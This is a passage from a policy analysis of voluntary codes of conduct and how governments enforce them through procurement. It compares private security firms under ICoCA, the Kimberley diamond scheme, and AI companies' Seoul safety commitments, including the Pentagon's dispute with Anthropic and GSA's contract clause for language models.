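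The worry that companies will weaken the standard applies mainly to laws that let them write it. A diamond dealer cannot rewrite the requirements for a Kimberley certificate, and a Swiss security firm cannot remove parts of the code it dislikes. In the EU, an AI company that writes a vague framework still has to satisfy the Commission that it meets the Act's duties.

California's approach had a practical advantage, however. Because companies already had frameworks, legislators could make them enforceable without first deciding how much risk was acceptable, which experts still disagreed about. The state could leave that question open and still set minimum requirements for the parts of a framework that are easiest to specify, such as an outside test before release or a named executive responsible for stopping a release. A company could then no longer avoid a fine by promising less than the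 minimum, though it could still promise more.

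## Can government buyers enforce a code of conduct?

Governments can require their suppliers to follow a voluntary code and stop hiring those that break it. US agencies have done this with private security firms for more than a decade, and at least one firm holds a certificate that covers only its State Department work. A buyer can also use its purchasing power against a company's own safety limits. In 2026 the US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose.

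### How a code becomes a contract term

A buyer can limit bidding to companies that belong to a scheme or hold a certificate. The contract can then require the company to keep following the code and to provide evidence, such as incident reports or access to staff. If the company breaks the code, the buyer can withhold payment, end the contract or reject the company's next bid.

A firm that breaks the code can lose its ICoCA membership, but losing a large client could also take away much of its income. DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies how states govern security, noted that governments are often the largest single buyers of security services. It found little discussion of how they had used this buying power to promote human rights standards.

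### The Pentagon's clause for armed guards

The US defence law for the 2008 fiscal year required officials to include a clause on the selection, training, equipment and conduct of guards in contracts for security work in combat zones (Defense Department, 2011). The current version, *252.225-7039 Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (Defense Department, 2023), was still in the purchasing rules in August 2026. It requires contractors to "comply with ANSI/ASIS PSC.1-2012" or the international standard ISO 18788. ICoCA accepts both standards for certification.

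The Defense Department proposed adding the international standard because many countries do not accept other countries' national standards, so an American standard might have deterred foreign bidders. The clause does not mention ICoCA or require an outside certificate, so as worded, a company can comply without either.

The clause does give officials other evidence. A company must report every time its guards fire a weapon, come under attack, or kill or injure someone. It must also give government investigators relevant information and access to its guards.

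If guards break the rules, officials can make the company replace them at its own expense. Officials must also record the company's failure in databases that they consult before awarding later contracts, and they can cut or recover performance fees. The Defense Department's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplements* notes that these penalties do not replace the usual remedies, such as ending the contract for default. The smaller penalties are useful in a war zone, where dismissing the company could leave a base unguarded.

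### The State Department's membership rule

The State Department hires armed guards for American diplomats through its Worldwide Protective Services programme. In 2013 it said it "anticipates incorporating membership" in ICoCA as a bidding requirement for the next contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *State Department to Incorporate International Code of Conduct into Worldwide Protective Services*. The requirement depended on enough companies joining the new association.

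An undated ICoCA case study describes the rule that followed. A bidder must provide a letter from ICoCA confirming that it is a "member or transitional member in good standing". Under the 2020 tender, every company in a joint bid must be a member and comply with PSC.1. Subcontractors that deliver security services must also be members in good standing.

The State Department's *Worldwide Protective Services III* put the expected ceiling for that contract at $15 billion, over one year plus nine optional one-year extensions. ICoCA dates the contract from December 2021 to 2031. While the programme continues on these terms, a company that ICoCA suspends or expels also risks losing access to some of the industry's most valuable work.

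### What other buyers require

In ICoCA's *The United Kingdom* (2024), the British government says that ICoCA members protect some of its diplomatic missions, but on requiring membership it says only, "We encourage ICoCA membership where necessary". Swissinfo's *How a Swiss-based organisation is regulating military contractors* contrasts the American requirement with British references to ICoCA in procurement documents. Buzatu and Siebens, however, listed the United Kingdom and the UN among the buyers that require membership. Individual British tenders may still do so, but general encouragement leaves officials free to hire a non-member.

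An ICoCA factsheet (2020) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the UN among clients that "required or preferred" membership, affiliation or certification. A security firm can't tell from that wording whether it can win the work without joining. Switzerland's 2013 statute is a firmer rule because it applies whoever the client is.

### Did the requirements work?

The certificates themselves are the best evidence that contracts led firms to seek certification. Intertek, a certification company, first certified GardaWorld Federal Services against PSC.1 in May 2015, after the State Department's announcement and before the 2016 contract began (Intertek, 2024). The certificate covers only GardaWorld's work for the department's Worldwide Protective Services programme, so the company very probably obtained it for the department.

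ICoCA's case study also reports that eight companies held contracts between 2010 and 2017, and that four of them, including DynCorp and Torres International, did not win new ones. It attributes this to the four not being certified members or affiliates. But it reports that some companies won work under the next two contracts before they had joined, so lack of membership does not fully explain why the four did not. The late joiners are better evidence of the rule's influence, because ICoCA thinks they probably joined to meet their contractual obligations. Still, the dates suggest that officials did not always enforce the requirement at the start.

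Buyers can also start requiring membership because many firms have already joined. ICoCA (2022) reported that more clients were making membership compulsory in markets where it was already common, such as Iraq. If a buyer introduced a requirement for this reason, counting the firms that joined afterwards would overstate its effect.

There is much less evidence about the guards' conduct. ICoCA's case study gives no figures for abuses before and after the membership rule, and no results from government inspections. The State Department had also tightened its own supervision after contractors killed civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Its special agents now oversee the guards, who must complete 164 hours of approved training before deployment. If conduct improved, that supervision may have contributed more than ICoCA membership did.

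### Where a contract stops

A buyer that needs guards every day cannot easily dismiss the company that supplies them, and its threat to do so is less credible if no other company can do the job. ICoCA reports that the State Department hired the same companies in 2021 as in the previous round, which suggests that it had few alternatives.

Government buyers' rules cover subcontractors better than they used to. The Pentagon clause requires contractors to write the same duties into their subcontracts, and the State Department asks subcontractors to be ICoCA members. However, the State Department's rule covers companies that deliver security services, so it might not cover an agency that recruits guards in Uganda and charges them illegal fees.

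These terms also do not cover most other work. The Pentagon clause applies only in designated areas, such as those of combat or peace operations, so it does not cover guards working elsewhere on the same contract. Certificates can also be limited by location. The one that ICoCA (2025) issued to Triple Canopy covers security services in Iraq and Kuwait, so a client in another country cannot treat it as proof that an auditor checked the company's work there.

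### Washington starts buying AI

The Trump administration issued its first rules on AI purchasing in April 2025. Holland & Knight's *Trump Administration Issues AI Memoranda And Executive Order With Government Contracts Impacts* explains that "high impact" systems, which could affect people's rights or safety, need testing before deployment, impact assessments and continuous monitoring. Agencies had until April 2026 to stop using high-impact systems in ways that did not meet these requirements. The memorandum on the use of AI does not cover AI that is part of a national security system.

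In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The supplier would have to accept any legal use, even if its own policy prohibited it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic already had an agreement with the department, signed in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million. The main account of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

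These bans came from Anthropic's usage policy, not from the Seoul commitments, and were binding only as contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label US officials normally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He added that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

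The department argues that elected leaders and military commanders, not suppliers, should decide how to use a weapon or a piece of software. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He wrote that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

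Anthropic replied that it was not claiming a right to make military decisions. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department's strongest point is that someone using a system during an operation needs to know what it will do. But both restrictions were in the contract terms before the dispute, and the department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force. Officials have also described the limits more broadly than the court did. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management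 and weapons development.

### Two courts, two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but did not accept that it could impose sweeping penalties for the company's views.

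A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions. But it held that the law depended on what the company did, not why, and that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the third judge dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

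The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that the court's reasoning could reach well beyond AI. A logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection might also count as a risk. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The petition was still pending on 20 November.

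The September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has established that figure. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November.

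Depending on a supplier also weakened the Pentagon's position. The Clearinghouse notes that the department required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. But Hegseth said that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If one of them can do the same work without the two restrictions, Anthropic's refusal limits what the company sells but not what the military can do. A buyer would find it much harder to get round a restriction that every leading laboratory shared.

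### The new clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the federal government, first tried to apply the Pentagon's demand more widely. The GSA's draft of 6 March 2026, quoted in Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, would have licensed the government to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Industry objected, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reported that the GSA dropped the broad licence in June.

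GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October. It covers contracts in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, suppliers must give agencies reasonable means to oversee the model, intervene and trace what it did. They must also report material violations of the clause, and security incidents that may affect government data, within 72 hours.

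The government may test a model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The table compares these terms with those for security firms.

| | Pentagon security clause | State Department protective contracts | GSA language model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main standard | PSC.1 or ISO 18788 | ICoCA membership and PSC.1 | The clause's own rules on data and oversight |
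| Evidence | Incident reports and access for investigators | Letter from ICoCA | Government tests and reports from the supplier |
| Subcontractors | Same duties in designated areas | Must be members if they provide security | Covered if they handle government data |
| Main consequence of failure | Replacement of guards, lost fees or termination | No letter of good standing | Suspension of use or termination |

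None of these GSA duties requires a developer to follow its safety framework or hold back a model that crosses a risk threshold, so a company could protect government data as required and still break its Seoul commitments. The clause also covers companies that build products on someone else's model. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), these companies remain responsible for meeting the clause's terms, even though they may depend on the developer to tell them about incidents or changes to the model.

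An agency that wanted to copy the State Department's approach could require each bidder to publish a framework and prove compliance with it. The State Department can ask ICoCA for a letter about a security firm, but the Seoul commitments created no body that could write such a letter about an AI company. The agency would have to do its own assessment, name an approved auditor or accept the company's word.

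## Why do companies join, stay out or leave?

Companies tend to join a voluntary scheme when the benefits of membership outweigh the burdens. Whether they then keep its rules depends on how likely the scheme is to catch a breach and how much expulsion would harm them. This reasoning, known as club theory, fits the record of the private security code well. It is less useful for explaining the Seoul commitments, because signing required so little that companies with quite different motives could all do it.

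### Club theory

Economists call something a club good if many people can use it at once but the owner can keep others out, as with a golf course. Clean air is a public good, because nobody can stop others from breathing it. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) uses this distinction to explain voluntary environmental programmes. Members pay to produce a public good, such as cleaner air, and in return they may use the programme's name. The name is a club good, because outsiders cannot use it and one member's use leaves no less for the others.

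A company could reduce its pollution on its own, but customers are more likely to believe its promise if it joins a programme. They can rarely see what happens inside a factory, and a company can quietly change its own policy more easily than it can change a programme's rules.

The membership fee is usually a small part of the cost. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site, and keeping the certificate added further costs each year. Auditors might also uncover breaches of the law that a company would rather keep from regulators.

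Stricter standards make a programme's name more valuable but deter some companies from joining. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash studied this trade-off in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The programmes that offered companies the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, which Coglianese and Nash attributed to how agencies designed them. Agencies presumably ask more of companies when they offer a larger reward.

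The programme also needs a way to deal with free riders, companies that use its name without doing the work. If too many members cheat, customers stop trusting the name and honest members lose the benefit of membership. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as ways to prevent this.

### A worked example

Suppose a security firm is deciding whether to join an association. All the numbers here are invented:

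- Fees and paperwork cost $50,000 a year, whether or not the firm follows the code.
- Following the code costs another $400,000 a year.
- Contracts open only to members add $600,000 a year to its profits, which is the contract premium.
- Expulsion would cost it $1 million in lost business.

If the firm joins and complies, it gains $600,000 and spends $450,000, so it is $150,000 better off than if it had stayed out. If it joins and cheats, it saves $400,000 of that spending but risks expulsion. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of expulsion is $100,000, and the cheating firm is $450,000 better off than if it had stayed out. With a 50% chance, the expected cost is $500,000, and the firm is only $50,000 better off than if it had stayed out.

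| Invented case | Contract premium | Chance of detection | Join and comply | Join and cheat | Stay out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitoring | $600,000 | 50% | +$150,000 | +$50,000 | 0 | Comply |
| Weak monitoring | $600,000 | 10% | +$150,000 | +$450,000 | 0 | Cheat |
| Good monitoring, small premium | $300,000 | 50% | −$150,000 | −$250,000 | 0 | Stay out |
| Weak monitoring, small premium | $300,000 | 10% | −$150,000 | +$150,000 | 0 | Cheat |

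Complying pays better than cheating when it costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of expulsion. In this example, the chance of detection must be at least 40%. If expulsion cost $5 million, an 8% chance would be enough, so a severe penalty can partly make up for weak monitoring.

The last row of the table shows how cheating can drive honest firms out of a club. If clients learn that many members cheat, they will pay a smaller premium to hire members. Once the premium falls to $300,000, honest firms lose money and leave, while cheats still profit and stay.

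The example leaves out a good deal. With a smaller premium, a firm would probably also lose less if it were expelled, so cheating would be more tempting. Some firms also break rules because they are inexperienced. Potoski and Prakash note that small companies often join because a customer insists, even though they lack the managers to do the work. Training would help these companies more than a heavier penalty.

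### Diamonds: a club with customs officers

Prakash and Potoski's *Voluntary Programs* (2009) attributes the uneven success of such schemes to differences in their standards and enforcement. Its chapter on the Kimberley Process, by the political scientist Virginia Haufler, refers in its title to "public enforcement of a private regime".

The Kimberley Process is unusually good at keeping outsiders from its benefits because customs officers enforce it. A diamond dealer without access to certificates loses nearly the whole lawful market, whereas a security firm that stays out of ICoCA loses only some clients. In the worked example, the premium would be most of the dealer's business, and few dealers could afford to give it up.

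The members of the Kimberley Process are governments, so when a country is suspended, even its honest dealers lose access to the market, as miners in the Central African Republic did. In countries in good standing, careful dealers share the reputation of less careful competitors. Companies therefore have a strong reason to obtain certificates but little reason to do more than the certificates require.

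Haufler has also argued that two risks drive companies to regulate themselves: that governments will impose rules and that activists will mobilise (quoted in IMPACT's *The Kimberley*, 2017). The diamond trade faced both in 2000, when the UN was restricting imports and the industry feared a boycott. Companies supported the scheme largely to protect their existing sales.

### What happened when the security code began to cost money

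More than 700 companies signed the security code before any association existed to charge them fees, inspect them or expel them. Even a small benefit was therefore reason enough to sign, whether or not a company meant to follow the code.

ICoCA made membership more expensive. Besides undergoing monitoring and completing yearly self-assessments, companies must pay an application fee and annual dues, according to ICoCA (2020). Far fewer companies took part on these terms. An early count was 147 companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway joins the ICoCA as a government member*. By October 2017 there were 101, only nine of them certified, according to ICoCA's *Membership Update October 2017* (2017).

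| Date | Companies taking part | What they had accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before ICoCA's founding in 2013 | More than 700 | Signature of the code |
| ICoCA's early years | 147 | Membership |
| October 2017 | 101 | Membership; nine certified |
| March 2023 | 120 | Membership or affiliation |
| October 2025 | 177 | 85 certified, 22 working towards it, 70 affiliates |

This is what club theory predicts, but it does not show that about 600 companies had planned to break the code. Some may have closed, merged or stopped working in dangerous places. Others may have behaved well but had no client willing to pay them to prove it, like the firm in the third row of the worked example.

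Between September 2016 and October 2017, 23 companies joined and 23 others stopped being members, so the total stayed the same even though nearly a quarter of the membership was new.

In 2017 ICoCA again made membership more demanding. Under its *Approved Amendment to the Code of Conduct*, companies without a certificate had at most two years to get one, starting in April 2018 for existing members. Potoski and Prakash argue that companies may hesitate to join an association because it could tighten its rules after they have spent money on joining. They suggest giving members a say over the rules or requiring large majorities to change them. ICoCA does both. Its member companies can vote, and its board cannot decide anything without directors from all three groups. By 2020 the time limit for certification was three years, which made membership easier for firms that needed longer.

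Affiliation costs even less because affiliates need no certificate, but they have no vote. Potoski and Prakash describe a similar solution in LEED, a green building programme whose four levels let participants choose how much to spend. Most of ICoCA's growth has come from affiliates. In October 2025 it had 70 affiliates and 107 full members, only six more full members than eight years earlier. But the number of certified companies had risen from nine to 85, so ICoCA also persuaded far more firms to accept an audit.

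Many companies still consider joining ICoCA but do not apply. ICoCA's *Membership Update Q2 2024* (2024) recorded 28 new expressions of interest that quarter but only eight applications. ICoCA admitted three companies and terminated five. A single quarter may be unrepresentative, and some of the 28 may have applied later. But ICoCA grew from 120 members and affiliates in March 2023 (*Membership Update Q1 2023*, 2023) to 177 in October 2025, so that quarter's losses were not typical.

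### What the companies say

Several member companies quoted on ICoCA's website give commercial reasons for joining. The head of Metropolitan Security in Lebanon says membership gives his firm a competitive advantage. An Italian company says its corporate clients, especially the publicly owned ones, value membership. Others mention help with writing policies, and the head of a firm in Mauritius says membership improves employee engagement. ICoCA chose these testimonials to attract new members, so they are not a fair sample. Still, companies that joined mainly on principle had no obvious need to mention clients.

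In a press release, the managing director of TorchStone Page, a founding member, said that joining asserted a "strong commitment" to responsible security work. The company also mentioned in the release the State Department's expected membership rule for its next protective services contract. TorchStone Page did not say that it joined to win that contract, but the timing makes this a reasonable inference.

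Companies may not know who rewards them for joining. When Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three plants certified to ISO 14001, only one thought the certificate sent a message to consumers. Another thought suppliers noticed it, and the third complained that her parent company hardly used it in marketing. All nine environmental regulators they spoke to recognised the standard, and one called it the "gold standard" of its kind. Most of the public has never heard of the scheme, so for many companies the audience that matters may be a regulator or a large business customer.

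### Leaving, and staying out of a code backed by law

X's record fits this reasoning. In 2025 it left GIFCT, which sets conditions for its members, but in 2024 it was still listed as a member of the Christchurch Call, which required little of it in practice. X said it left GIFCT to focus on internal safety work. It may have found membership more trouble than it was worth, or wanted to escape criticism from other members. Club theory can't establish why X left, but it does explain why other members would worry about X's seat on the board, since one member's poor reputation makes GIFCT's name less valuable to all of them.

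A company that wants to ignore the Christchurch Call or the Seoul commitments has less reason to resign, because resigning would attract attention and staying is almost no burden. The number of exits is therefore a poor measure of how many companies have lost interest in a scheme without enforcement.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a different choice, because the AI Act applies to them whether or not they sign. A company might refuse to sign because it thinks it can comply with the Act more cheaply by its own methods, or because it disagrees with the interpretation of the Act in the code.

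Regulators may also treat members more leniently without saying so. Potoski and Prakash cite research on 33/50, a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency programme. The agency had promised participants no preferential treatment, yet inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other companies. If European officials behave the same way, a company that rejects the code can expect more questions from them.

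### Who joined at Seoul, and who did not?

The Seoul commitments have no fee, no auditor and no procedure for expulsion. In the worked example, the expected penalty for cheating would then be zero, so a company would gain from signing even if the only benefit was a day of good publicity. One would expect most invited companies to sign and some of them to do nothing afterwards. By December 2025, six of the twenty signatories had published no framework.

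It is harder to explain why twelve did publish one. The largest companies may have had the most to lose if the public came to distrust the whole industry. Potoski and Prakash found that large companies often lead industry schemes because a competitor's accident can damage their reputation too. The earlier White House commitments show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues found that early signatories tended to score higher on keeping them, and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, scored lowest. Companies that already do much of what a scheme requires can join early without changing much.

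Some promises are easy for a company to make because they hardly apply to it. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House asked some companies to protect model weights even though they largely do not develop models. The original text covered only models more powerful than any in the industry. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best. The new wording could apply to companies behind the frontier, but it also made a signature weaker evidence of how dangerous a company's models were.

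Several of China's leading developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, did not join the Seoul commitments but signed the Chinese text of December 2024. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version, which added a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues do not report why they chose one text over the other. They probably did so because their own government's opinion matters more to them than the opinions of Britain and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit. Chinese law already requires providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

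The three Chinese companies that did sign at Seoul or soon afterwards, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published no framework by December 2025. There are several possible explanations, all of them inferred:

- **Their regulators asked for other things.** Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security, so a policy on catastrophic risk would not by itself have satisfied a regulator.
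- **They thought the promise did not yet apply.** The commitments concern frontier models, and a company behind the leaders might see no need for a framework.
- **They did the work privately.** DeepSeek, which did not sign at Seoul, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. The three signatories may have done something similar.
- **They lacked the expertise.** This became less convincing in July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, published a detailed framework for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk.

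Nationality alone does not explain the missing frameworks, since Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral in France and TII in the United Arab Emirates had not published theirs either. All six companies had in common that the Seoul text gave nobody the power to penalise them.

### Other explanations, and how to test them

A company may also join to forestall regulation, because a voluntary scheme can persuade the public and legislators that someone is already dealing with the problem. Potoski and Prakash accept that this happens, citing US climate programmes under President George W. Bush, which were voluntary when they could have been mandatory. But they point out that a wish to forestall regulation cannot explain why campaign groups, which usually want stricter rules, also set up schemes.

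The AI companies' White House commitments don't show whether the companies wanted regulation. The companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so a company could have signed either as a temporary measure before regulation it wanted or to delay regulation it opposed. Lobbying is better evidence of a company's motives. A company that signs a promise and then fights a law requiring the same conduct probably valued the promise because it was voluntary. But OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 and later asked the state to toughen it, so a company's motives can also change, or it may prefer strict rules once they bind its competitors too.

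Companies may also join because of peer pressure at summits. Potoski and Prakash note that outsiders may punish companies for staying out of a scheme without rewarding those that join. A chief executive might sign only to avoid being the one who refused. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI all signed the Seoul commitments three days before the Paris summit. That timing fits peer pressure, but it also fits a wish for the publicity a summit provides. Invitation lists and correspondence with the host governments would show which companies officials had pressed and which had asked to sign.

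Employees may also demand safety commitments, especially where companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers. Some managers believe that their industry needs higher standards. Companies can sign the same commitment for different reasons, so what they did before and after signing is better evidence of their motives.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Evidence that would help |
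|---|---|---|
| Reputation and contracts | Companies join when clients start to require it, and leave when clients stop | Tender rules and the dates on which bidders joined |
| Forestalling regulation | Companies join when a law looks likely, and lose interest once it passes or fails | Lobbying records and internal memos |
| Peer pressure | Companies sign in groups around summits, with little follow-up | Invitations, correspondence and publication dates |
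| Employees' demands | Companies with mobile, outspoken staff join first and keep more promises | Petitions, resignations and staff surveys |
| Sincere belief | Companies follow the standard before signing, and when it costs them money | Internal test records and decisions to delay a product |

We could learn more about companies' motives from a change in one incentive, with the others held constant, than from any company's own account. SB 53 made such a change in January 2026, when it began requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework but left smaller ones free to choose. If smaller Seoul signatories stop updating their frameworks now that the law has passed, heading off regulation was probably a large part of their motive. If they keep improving them without any client or regulator requiring it, sincere belief or pressure from their own staff becomes a more likely motive.

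## Who catches companies that break their commitments?

Campaign groups, journalists and researchers have exposed many of the known cases of companies breaking international commitments. They can embarrass a company or a government but cannot punish it, so the outcome depends on whether someone with more power acts on their findings. Their access to evidence also varies. A researcher can visit a diamond field and talk to the miners, but most of the evidence about an AI model's safety tests stays inside the company that ran them.

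### What groups can do without legal power

A campaign group can investigate and publish its findings. It can file a complaint with a body that accepts them, such as ICoCA, or publicly accuse a company of breaking a law that only officials can enforce, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. It can also brief legislators and buyers. If the group takes part in a scheme, it can leave so that the scheme can no longer cite its support.

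The campaign against conflict diamonds began with an investigation. In 1997 Charmian Gooch, a founding director of Global Witness, went to Antwerp after learning through research in Angola that diamonds were funding the war. In a statement reproduced with AFP's *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011), she recalled a trader there telling her that if he didn't buy the stones, somebody else would. Global Witness launched its public campaign in late 1998, and the Kimberley Process was in force just over four years later. Although the campaigners had no power over the diamond trade, companies and governments feared that shoppers would believe them.

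### The arrest of Farai Maguwu

Local researchers often take greater risks than campaigners in London or Ottawa. In 2010 Farai Maguwu ran the Centre for Research and Development, a Zimbabwean group that documented violence by security forces in the Marange diamond fields. The Kimberley Process had appointed Abbey Chikane, a South African, to monitor whether Zimbabwe was meeting the scheme's requirements.

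According to Amnesty International's *Zimbabwean Human Rights Defender Bailed* (2010), Maguwu spoke to Chikane about the abuses on 26 May 2010. Amnesty International UK noted that Chikane wrote in his own report that state intelligence officers were present. Chikane reportedly passed information from Maguwu to state security officials (Amnesty International, 2010).

The day after the meeting, intelligence agents raided Maguwu's home, took documents and equipment, and arrested his nephew (Global Witness, 2010). Maguwu went into hiding, but the authorities arrested him on 3 June and accused him of publishing falsehoods against the state, which carried a sentence of up to 20 years. The case rested on the allegation that he had given Chikane a report about the abuses, which he denied, according to the human rights federation FIDH (2010).

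Maguwu spent more than five weeks in detention before he got bail on 12 July. Government lawyers withdrew the charges in October but kept the right to reinstate them, as Amnesty International's *Zimbabwe court drops charges against diamond fields activist* (2010) reported.

The charges against Maguwu were withdrawn a week before a Kimberley meeting. *Charges against Zim NGO Maguwu Dropped a Week before KP Meeting* (Golan, 2010) suggested that this could be a political decision to ease international pressure. NGOs had demanded Maguwu's release at a Kimberley meeting that summer, and the World Diamond Council said the case had "cast a shadow" over the scheme's negotiations with Zimbabwe, according to JCK. If Golan was right, the Kimberley Process helped free Maguwu after its own monitor had put him in danger.

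The case gave other witnesses good reason to fear prison if they spoke. Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos* described state agents harassing other local researchers, including members of the scheme's Civil Society Coalition, who tried to document abuses and smuggling. Global Witness later complained that a draft agreement on Marange did not protect the local groups meant to monitor conditions there. An inspection that relies on local witnesses will miss a good deal if they are afraid to speak.

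### Two founders leave the Kimberley Process

In June 2011 the Civil Society Coalition walked out of a Kimberley meeting in Kinshasa to protest the scheme's failure to deal with human rights abuses (Global Witness, 2011). It then boycotted that year's plenary, after considering withdrawing completely, according to JCK's *NGOs Boycotting Kimberley Process Meeting* (2011).

Global Witness left the Kimberley Process on 5 December, soon after the scheme authorised two companies to export diamonds from Marange. In its exit statement, it accused the scheme of failing to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, rule-breaking by Venezuela, and corruption and violence in Zimbabwe. Gooch also pointed out that nobody independent verified the industry's System of Warranties. She wanted governments to legally require diamond companies to investigate their supply chains and undergo outside audits.

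The World Diamond Council replied that those who leave a process can no longer contribute to it. Even-Zohar defended the Kimberley Process in DW's *Protest against blood diamonds*, expecting change to come gradually and noting that the scheme had brought Israel and Lebanon to the same table.

IMPACT also left the Kimberley Process, on 14 December 2017, at the end of a plenary in Brisbane. The group, then called Partnership Africa Canada, had published the January 2000 report on Sierra Leone. Its 2016 research found that diamonds from the Central African Republic were entering the legal trade through Cameroon despite the embargo, according to IMPACT's *Non Profit Announces Departure from Conflict Diamonds Certification Scheme* (2017).

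IMPACT (2017) told the plenary that governments' controls could not trace diamonds well enough to show that they were clean, which gave consumers "a false confidence". It also objected to a growing tolerance for personal attacks on civil-society members. Sanderson (2018) reported in *‘Blood diamond’ agreement fails consumers, says NGO* that IMPACT's departure left only one international NGO in the scheme.

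### Did leaving change anything?

There is little sign that either exit produced reform. The definition of conflict diamonds was the same on 30 November 2026 as when Global Witness left. In the week of that departure, the remaining coalition members issued a list of demands, which included:

- independent monitoring alongside the governments' own inspections;
- publication of all monitoring reports;
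- graduated penalties for breaches;
- an end to decisions by consensus;
- a small professional secretariat.

The Kimberley Process still decides by consensus, and its inspection reports almost never become public. It now has a secretariat, but according to IDEX Online, the industry's representative was still asking participants to agree on the secretariat's budget when the 2026 plenary opened. No public record links the secretariat to the exits.

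Club theory may explain why two of the Kimberley Process's founders had so little leverage. Customs officers demand a Kimberley certificate regardless of which NGOs attend the meetings, so dealers lost no sales when Global Witness left. A similar departure could do more damage to ICoCA, where membership is valuable partly because clients trust the association.

Staying has not produced much reform either. At the end of the 2025 plenary, the coalition's coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, said that its wording on "systematic or widespread violence" had neared consensus after more than eight years. The wider proposal then failed. Some benefits of leaving would also be hard to detect. An exit may have led some shoppers to ask jewellers better questions, but no figures exist to test this.

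### Why the others stay

IMPACT's director, Joanne Lebert, said the other coalition members were "equally dissatisfied" and suggested that IMPACT's exit might "open the floodgates", according to Devex's *Can the EU revive a troubled scheme against conflict diamonds*. No wave of exits followed. Nine member organisations met in Antwerp in February 2018 and chose the Zimbabwe Environmental Law Association as their new coordinator (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition (2018)).

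In JCK's *Why So Many Hate The Kimberley Process*, Shamiso Mtisi, who coordinated the coalition for the association, gave the coalition's main reason for staying in the process. He said some officials ignore the outside world and do not even read newspapers, but campaigners can press them in person at a Kimberley meeting. He called the system broken but said, "for the sake of presenting our issues, we stay."

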